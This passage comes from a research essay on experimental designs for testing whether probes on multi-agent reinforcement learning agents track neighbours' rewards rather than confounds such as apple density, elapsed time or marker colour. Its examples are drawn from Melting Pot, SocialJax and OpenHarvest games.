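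The partner's behaviour determines whether colour also affects the probed agent's future reward. Some of the scripted partners that Agapiou and colleagues built for Coins retaliate. If the probed agent takes a single wrong-coloured coin, one of these partners takes coins of both colours for the next 100 steps, and the probed agent loses points. Taking a wrong-coloured coin then predicts losses for both players, so a probe could rely on the agent's own expected reward. With a partner that never retaliates, this link disappears, but a selfish agent then has no reason to notice the colour.

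Mushrooms has four kinds of item. With five players, they pay:

| Mushroom | Player that eats it | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 |
| Orange | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Players receive rewards wherever they are, so their distance from the food no longer limits what they gain. Blue mushrooms also separate the agent's own reward from a neighbour's. If the neighbour eats one, the probed agent gains 0.75 and the neighbour gains nothing, and the reverse happens if the probed agent eats it. A probe that relied on the agent's own reward would get both cases wrong. If a third player eats it, both gain 0.75, so these cases don't separate the two rewards.

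In Mushrooms, others' reward is still linked to digestion time and regrowth. A player can't move while it digests, which takes 10 steps for a red mushroom, 15 for a green one and 20 for a blue one, so a probe could associate long pauses with high rewards for others. Eating a blue mushroom can also make red, green and blue ones regrow, while eating a red one can only make red ones regrow, so eating a blue mushroom raises everyone's later reward. Measuring the probe's prediction on the step when someone eats, and using only that step's reward as the label, avoids both problems.

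Selfish agents in SocialJax ate about 4 blue mushrooms per episode, compared with about 20 for agents trained on a common reward. A thousand episodes of selfish play would therefore contain several thousand natural test cases.

### Berries worth more to some players

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players eat berries of three colours. By default, eight prefer red and eight prefer green. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 point for eating any other berry. Players can also replant unripe berries in a different colour. Each unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 · b per step, where b is the number of berries of its colour on the map.

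The map has 348 berry plants, 116 of each colour at the start, so about 0.2 berries ripen per step while all of them are unripe. If the players replant the whole map in one colour, the rate rises to about 0.6. An entirely red map and an entirely green map have the same number of berries and the same ripening rate, but a neighbour that prefers red earns twice as much per berry on the red map, so its reward can change while the food supply stays the same.

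The agent's own value is still confounded with the reward of neighbours that share its taste. If the probed agent prefers red, changing the map from green to red doubles the reward per berry for it and its red-preferring neighbours and halves it for the others. The test therefore needs neighbours of both kinds. It also needs labels for individual players, because the change hardly affects the group's average reward. If the other fifteen players eat equally often, they average 1.47 points per berry on the red map and 1.53 on the green one.

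The game doesn't show players' tastes directly. A player takes on the colour it last planted, and may turn white when it eats. The probed agent could learn that players that plant red tend to prefer red, but a probe could then succeed by detecting a player's current colour.

### Buttons, keys and high branches

Hughes and colleagues built three small games in which two agents occupy separate rooms and a button changes who has apples. In Dictate, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can send its uneaten apples to the right room. In the other two games, Give and Take, both rooms have apples, but the left has twice as many. In Give, the left agent can add apples to the right room, and in Take, the right agent can remove all the remaining apples from the left room.

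Suppose that the larger supply is 20 apples, that Give adds 10, and that someone presses the button before either agent has eaten:

| Game | Presser's future reward | Other agent's future reward | Total apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | Falls by 20 | Rises by 20 | No change |
| Give | No change | Rises by 10 | Rises by 10 |
| Take | No change | Falls by 20 | Falls by 20 |

Dictate separates the other agent's reward from total supply, while Give and Take separate it from the presser's own reward. None of the games separates the other agent's reward from the apples in its room, because that agent eventually eats them all.

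Selfish agents didn't use the buttons. Agents penalised for earning more than others pressed them significantly more often in Give and Dictate, even though pressing in Dictate could only reduce the apples they ate. Agents penalised for earning less than others pressed the button in Take, which gained them no apples. The penalties therefore changed behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the agents had learned to track others' welfare on their own, because Hughes and colleagues gave them every player's smoothed reward as an input.

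If the left agent never presses the button in Dictate, the right agent always earns zero, so a probe has no variation in reward to predict. A researcher studying selfish agents would therefore need to trigger the button at random times. The probed agent would also need to see the other room or learn what happened there some other way.

Other games change whether an agent can reach a resource. In Daycare, another Melting Pot game, a parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, but a child can pick it only from shrubs. A full tree and a full shrub look equally plentiful, but the child needs help to eat from the tree. The parent's reward still depends on the child, however, because a child that goes 200 steps without eating leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent can't earn anything.

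In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards studied two agents that share one key. Each agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both earn another point when both doors are open. After the first agent has opened its door, the second can benefit only if the first drops the key. Moving the key therefore changes the second agent's prospects without changing the number of keys. But the shared bonus ties the first agent's prospects to the second's, so a probing study would have to train agents without it. Ordinary play may also provide few successes, since in the basic version all nine learning algorithms ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random.

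Two of Melting Pot's Clean Up scenarios can help separate other players' income from elapsed time. In each, four scripted players alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 steps of eating, but they clean first in one scenario and eat first in the other. At step 300, they are eating in the first scenario and cleaning in the second, so elapsed time alone can't predict their income across both.

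### Hidden payoffs in OpenHarvest

OpenHarvest, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026 as part of OpenSocialJax, makes an apple's value depend on which of five colours and three ripeness stages it has. For each colour, the game randomly assigns three reward levels to the three stages. In a published example, cyan apples are worth 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 overripe. The game assigns three regrowth levels separately, so the most valuable stage does not always regrow fastest. There are 6^10, or about 60 million, possible sets of rules. Each episode uses one set for five trials of up to 400 steps each.

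An invented example shows how much varying the reward per apple can weaken the link between apple count and reward. Suppose the number of apples that the others eat exactly follows the number on the map and has a standard deviation of half its mean. If every apple is worth the same, the count explains all the variance in the others' reward. If all the apples in a window give 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point each, with equal probability and independently of the count, the count explains only 41% of the variance.

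An agent's own rewards are still linked to others' rewards, because an apple is worth the same to every player. An agent that has learned which apples are valuable to itself has also learned which are valuable to its neighbours. Time is still a confound too, because every apple starts a trial unripe and then ripens, so the value of the available apples can change in the same way in every trial of an episode.

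Guo and colleagues built the game for language models, which receive a text description of their surroundings at every step. Five of the eight models they tested are open-source, so researchers could probe their activations. But the text lists what the agent has seen other players eat and how much reward the agent itself has received from each kind of apple. A probe could combine the two to calculate a neighbour's recent reward. A probing study would therefore need a baseline that receives the same text, and many more sets of rules than the three used in the main evaluation.

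Reusing the game with reinforcement learning agents would take more work because they would need memory to learn the payoffs within an episode. Guo and colleagues describe training agents to adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge. A simpler version could keep one set of rules throughout training. To separate own reward from others' reward, the researcher would also have to give players different payoffs for the same apple, as Allelopathic Harvest does.

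### A crossed design for Harvest

A modified Harvest could separate every confound at once, which none of these games does. The basic design independently varies the apple supply and the other agents' ability to benefit from it. Suppose a neighbour that can eat earns an average of 3 points over the next 25 steps when apples are plentiful and 1 point when they are scarce. A neighbour that can't eat earns nothing in either case.

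A probe that relies on apple density would predict 3 and 1 whether or not the neighbour could eat, giving an R² of −0.67 across the four average outcomes. A probe that tracks the neighbour's reward should respond to apple density only when the neighbour can eat. This interaction is harder to explain by density than a general rise or fall in the predictions would be.

The full design would vary four things:

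1. **Apple supply.** The orchard is plentiful or scarce, with an apple at the same distance from each neighbour in both cases.
2. **The others' situation.** They play normally, start farther from the apples, stand behind a wall that blocks their way, or eat without earning anything.
3. **Start time.** The test begins at step 50 or step 650, with the same orchard.
4. **Own access.** The probed agent can reach the apples or is behind a wall itself.

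These make 32 combinations. In each, the probed agent would watch for 25 steps before the researcher recorded the probe's prediction for the next 25. With 100 restarts per combination, the experiment would take 160,000 steps. The agents see the map from above, so a wall doesn't hide the apples behind it. Hughes and colleagues restricted access another way, by stopping some Harvest agents from gathering apples in sparse areas. In a probing test, the probed agent would need some sign that this restriction applied.

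The table shows how a probe's prediction should change depending on which variable it relies on, assuming it learned in ordinary play that early steps, plentiful apples and nearby apples mean high rewards. The table leaves out small effects of competition.

| Change to the game | Apple density | Elapsed time | Others' positions | Own value | Others' eating | Others' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
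| More apples | Up | Same | Same | Up | Up | Up |
| Later start | Same | Down | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Others start farther from apples | Same | Same | Down | Same | Down | Down |
| Wall blocks the others | Same | Same | Same | Same | Down | Down |
| Others eat but earn nothing | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Down |
| Wall blocks the probed agent | Same | Same | Same | Down | Same | Same |

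The later start should hardly affect the probed agent's own value, because 350 steps still remain and, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 350 steps away counts for only 3% as much as an immediate one. Competition can make some differences clearer. If a wall blocks the others, their reward should fall, while the probed agent's own value should rise slightly because more apples are left for it.

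Only the condition in which other players eat without earning points separates their reward from their eating. The probed agent must be able to tell that these players earn nothing, for example from a marker whose meaning it learned in training. But a selfish agent has little reason to learn what the marker means if marked players eat as much as the rest, because their eating affects its food supply and their points don't affect it. A selfish agent that fails this test but passes the others may be good at forecasting what its neighbours will eat without distinguishing that from what they earn.

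The researcher mainly compares the probe's average predictions across conditions, and needs the neighbours' actual rewards only to check that each change had its intended effect. Luck in who eats therefore matters less than it does for R². The researcher should still look at combinations of changes, because averages can hide interactions. For example, extra apples should raise the agent's own value only if the agent can reach them.

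### Using the same probe in the altered game

The researcher should train the probe on ordinary play and keep its weights fixed during the test. A new probe trained on the altered game could learn to predict the others' reward by combining apple density with the presence of a wall. Its success would show that the network contains enough information to predict their reward, but not that the original probe had been tracking it.

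Kramár and colleagues provide a precedent for this kind of transfer. They trained networks to predict reward using only ordinary play, then used them to compare altered states of both games. In Cleanup they moved players, waste or apples, and in Harvest they added or removed walls. The networks' predictions were effective for choosing alterations that raised or lowered total reward or inequality, and in some cases more effective than averaging several simulations of each option.

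Walls can also change who earns rewards without much affecting the total. Adding a randomly chosen wall in Harvest lowered the group's reward by an average of only 1.5 points from a baseline of 585. It raised the Gini index, a measure of inequality, by 0.015 from 0.314. When the researchers used simulations to choose the wall that would most increase inequality, the index rose by 0.099.

However, ranking alterations well doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for each one. The networks also had two advantages over a probe on an agent. They received the full game state, and the Harvest maps in their training data already had many arrangements of walls.

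A transferred probe can miss a welfare variable even in a familiar setting. In the running example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose one unit of the network encodes density exactly and another encodes the others' reward plus random noise with 19% of the reward's variance. With all quantities in standard units, the best linear probe for the others' reward gives the reward unit a weight of 0.50 and the density unit a weight of 0.45.

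If a wall then lowers the others' reward while density stays the same, the probe's prediction falls by only half as much as it should. The network contains a good estimate of the others' reward, but the probe also uses density to compensate for the noise. A partial response in the crossed design therefore doesn't show whether the network or the probe mixes the two quantities. Training a second probe on ordinary play plus one kind of alteration, then testing it on another kind, could help distinguish these possibilities.

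### Does the network still work in an unfamiliar game?

The main objection to altered games is that they may disrupt the network. An agent that has never encountered a full orchard at step 650, or a hungry neighbour behind a wall, may respond erratically. Its welfare variable could fail there even if it tracked the others' reward accurately in ordinary play, and it would then fail the test just as a pure resource-tracker would.

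Research on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, shows why this distinction matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. They still handled the obstacles well, which suggests that the change had not confused them and that they had learned to go to the end rather than to the coin.

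In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found something similar with a social cue. They trained an agent alongside an expert that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner anyway and lost points. A probing study tests what a variable inside an agent tracks rather than what the agent does, but it can check for competence in the same way as these experiments.

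In the altered Harvest, the researcher could check whether the agent still finds apples efficiently when it can reach them, and whether probes for apple density and neighbours' positions still work. The researcher could also test a sham change, such as a wall that matches the blocking wall in size and location but leaves a gap beside each neighbour. If predictions fall as much with this wall as with the blocking wall, unfamiliarity may explain the fall. If the other probes still work and only the blocking wall leaves the prediction too high, the network or the probe has probably failed to account for neighbours' access to apples.

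Rare moments in ordinary play, such as when the beam has removed a neighbour or a neighbour holds back beside an apple, avoid most of the unfamiliarity of a modified game. Hughes and colleagues also describe Harvest groups in which agents had a penalty for earning less than others. These agents ate many apples but lost a large part of their rewards to fines, so apples eaten and points earned diverged without any change to the game. However, such cases are few and don't occur at random. Agents may fine neighbours in particular places or at particular times, so the original confounds can return.

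Researchers can make the test conditions familiar to agents by including walls, late refills and unrewarded neighbours in a small share of training episodes. In CoinRun, agents missed the coin less often when the researchers had placed it randomly in some of the training levels. But this training might also teach a Harvest agent to represent which neighbours can eat, since a neighbour behind a wall doesn't compete with it. A positive result would then show that agents can learn this from varied games, not that the original agent had learned it from ordinary games. Researchers can reduce this problem by training with walls that block only the probed agent, then testing with walls that block its neighbours.

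Researchers can check whether the test can detect a representation of others' reward by running it on a positive control, an agent known to have one. Hughes and colleagues' agents are candidates because of the rewards they receive as inputs. Another option is to adapt the agents in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, which choose actions through estimates of named quantities, by adding others' future reward to those quantities. If a probe on the control agent passed the crossed test while the same kind of probe on the selfish agent failed, disruption by the unfamiliar game would be a less likely explanation for the selfish agent's result.

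A control agent that learns to estimate others' reward only from ordinary play may rely on apple density and fail for the same reason as a resource-tracker. Training the estimate on altered games prevents this, but makes those games more familiar to the control agent than to the selfish one. Supplying rewards as inputs also makes the two agents less comparable, because the control agent then doesn't need to infer rewards from what it sees. Passing the test shows that a probe can detect a robust welfare variable, but a selfish agent might have a weaker one that works only in ordinary play.

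Success in an unfamiliar game is therefore easier to interpret than failure, because unfamiliarity would usually make a correct prediction harder and is unlikely to produce the whole pattern in the table by chance. A new proxy could still produce part of that pattern. For instance, walls beside the neighbours might happen to lower the activations that the probe uses.

### Swapping what colours mean

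Colour is an especially easy proxy to introduce. If a red marker always means that a neighbour can't earn anything, a probe can predict that neighbour's reward from the marker alone. Blue mushrooms and coins of the partner's colour create the same problem.

One remedy is to train two groups of agents for which the marker colours have opposite meanings. In the first group, neighbours with red markers earn nothing and those with blue markers earn normally. In the second, the colours are reversed. The researcher fits a separate probe for each group on play without markers, then tests it on both colours. If red lowers the predictions in both groups, the networks are responding to the colour itself. If each group's predictions fall for its own no-reward colour, the networks have learned what the marker means. In Coins, a single agent could play as either colour, so a coin that harms its partner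 in one episode is harmless in another.

Drawing a new meaning for the marker's colour in each episode, as OpenHarvest does with payoffs, is a stricter test because the agent cannot rely on a fixed association between colour and reward and has to learn the current one from experience. If the marker concerns only what neighbours earn, the game must also show their rewards, for example with a bar that fills when a neighbour gains points. The researcher would then need to hide the bar before measuring the prediction, or the probe could simply read the bar.
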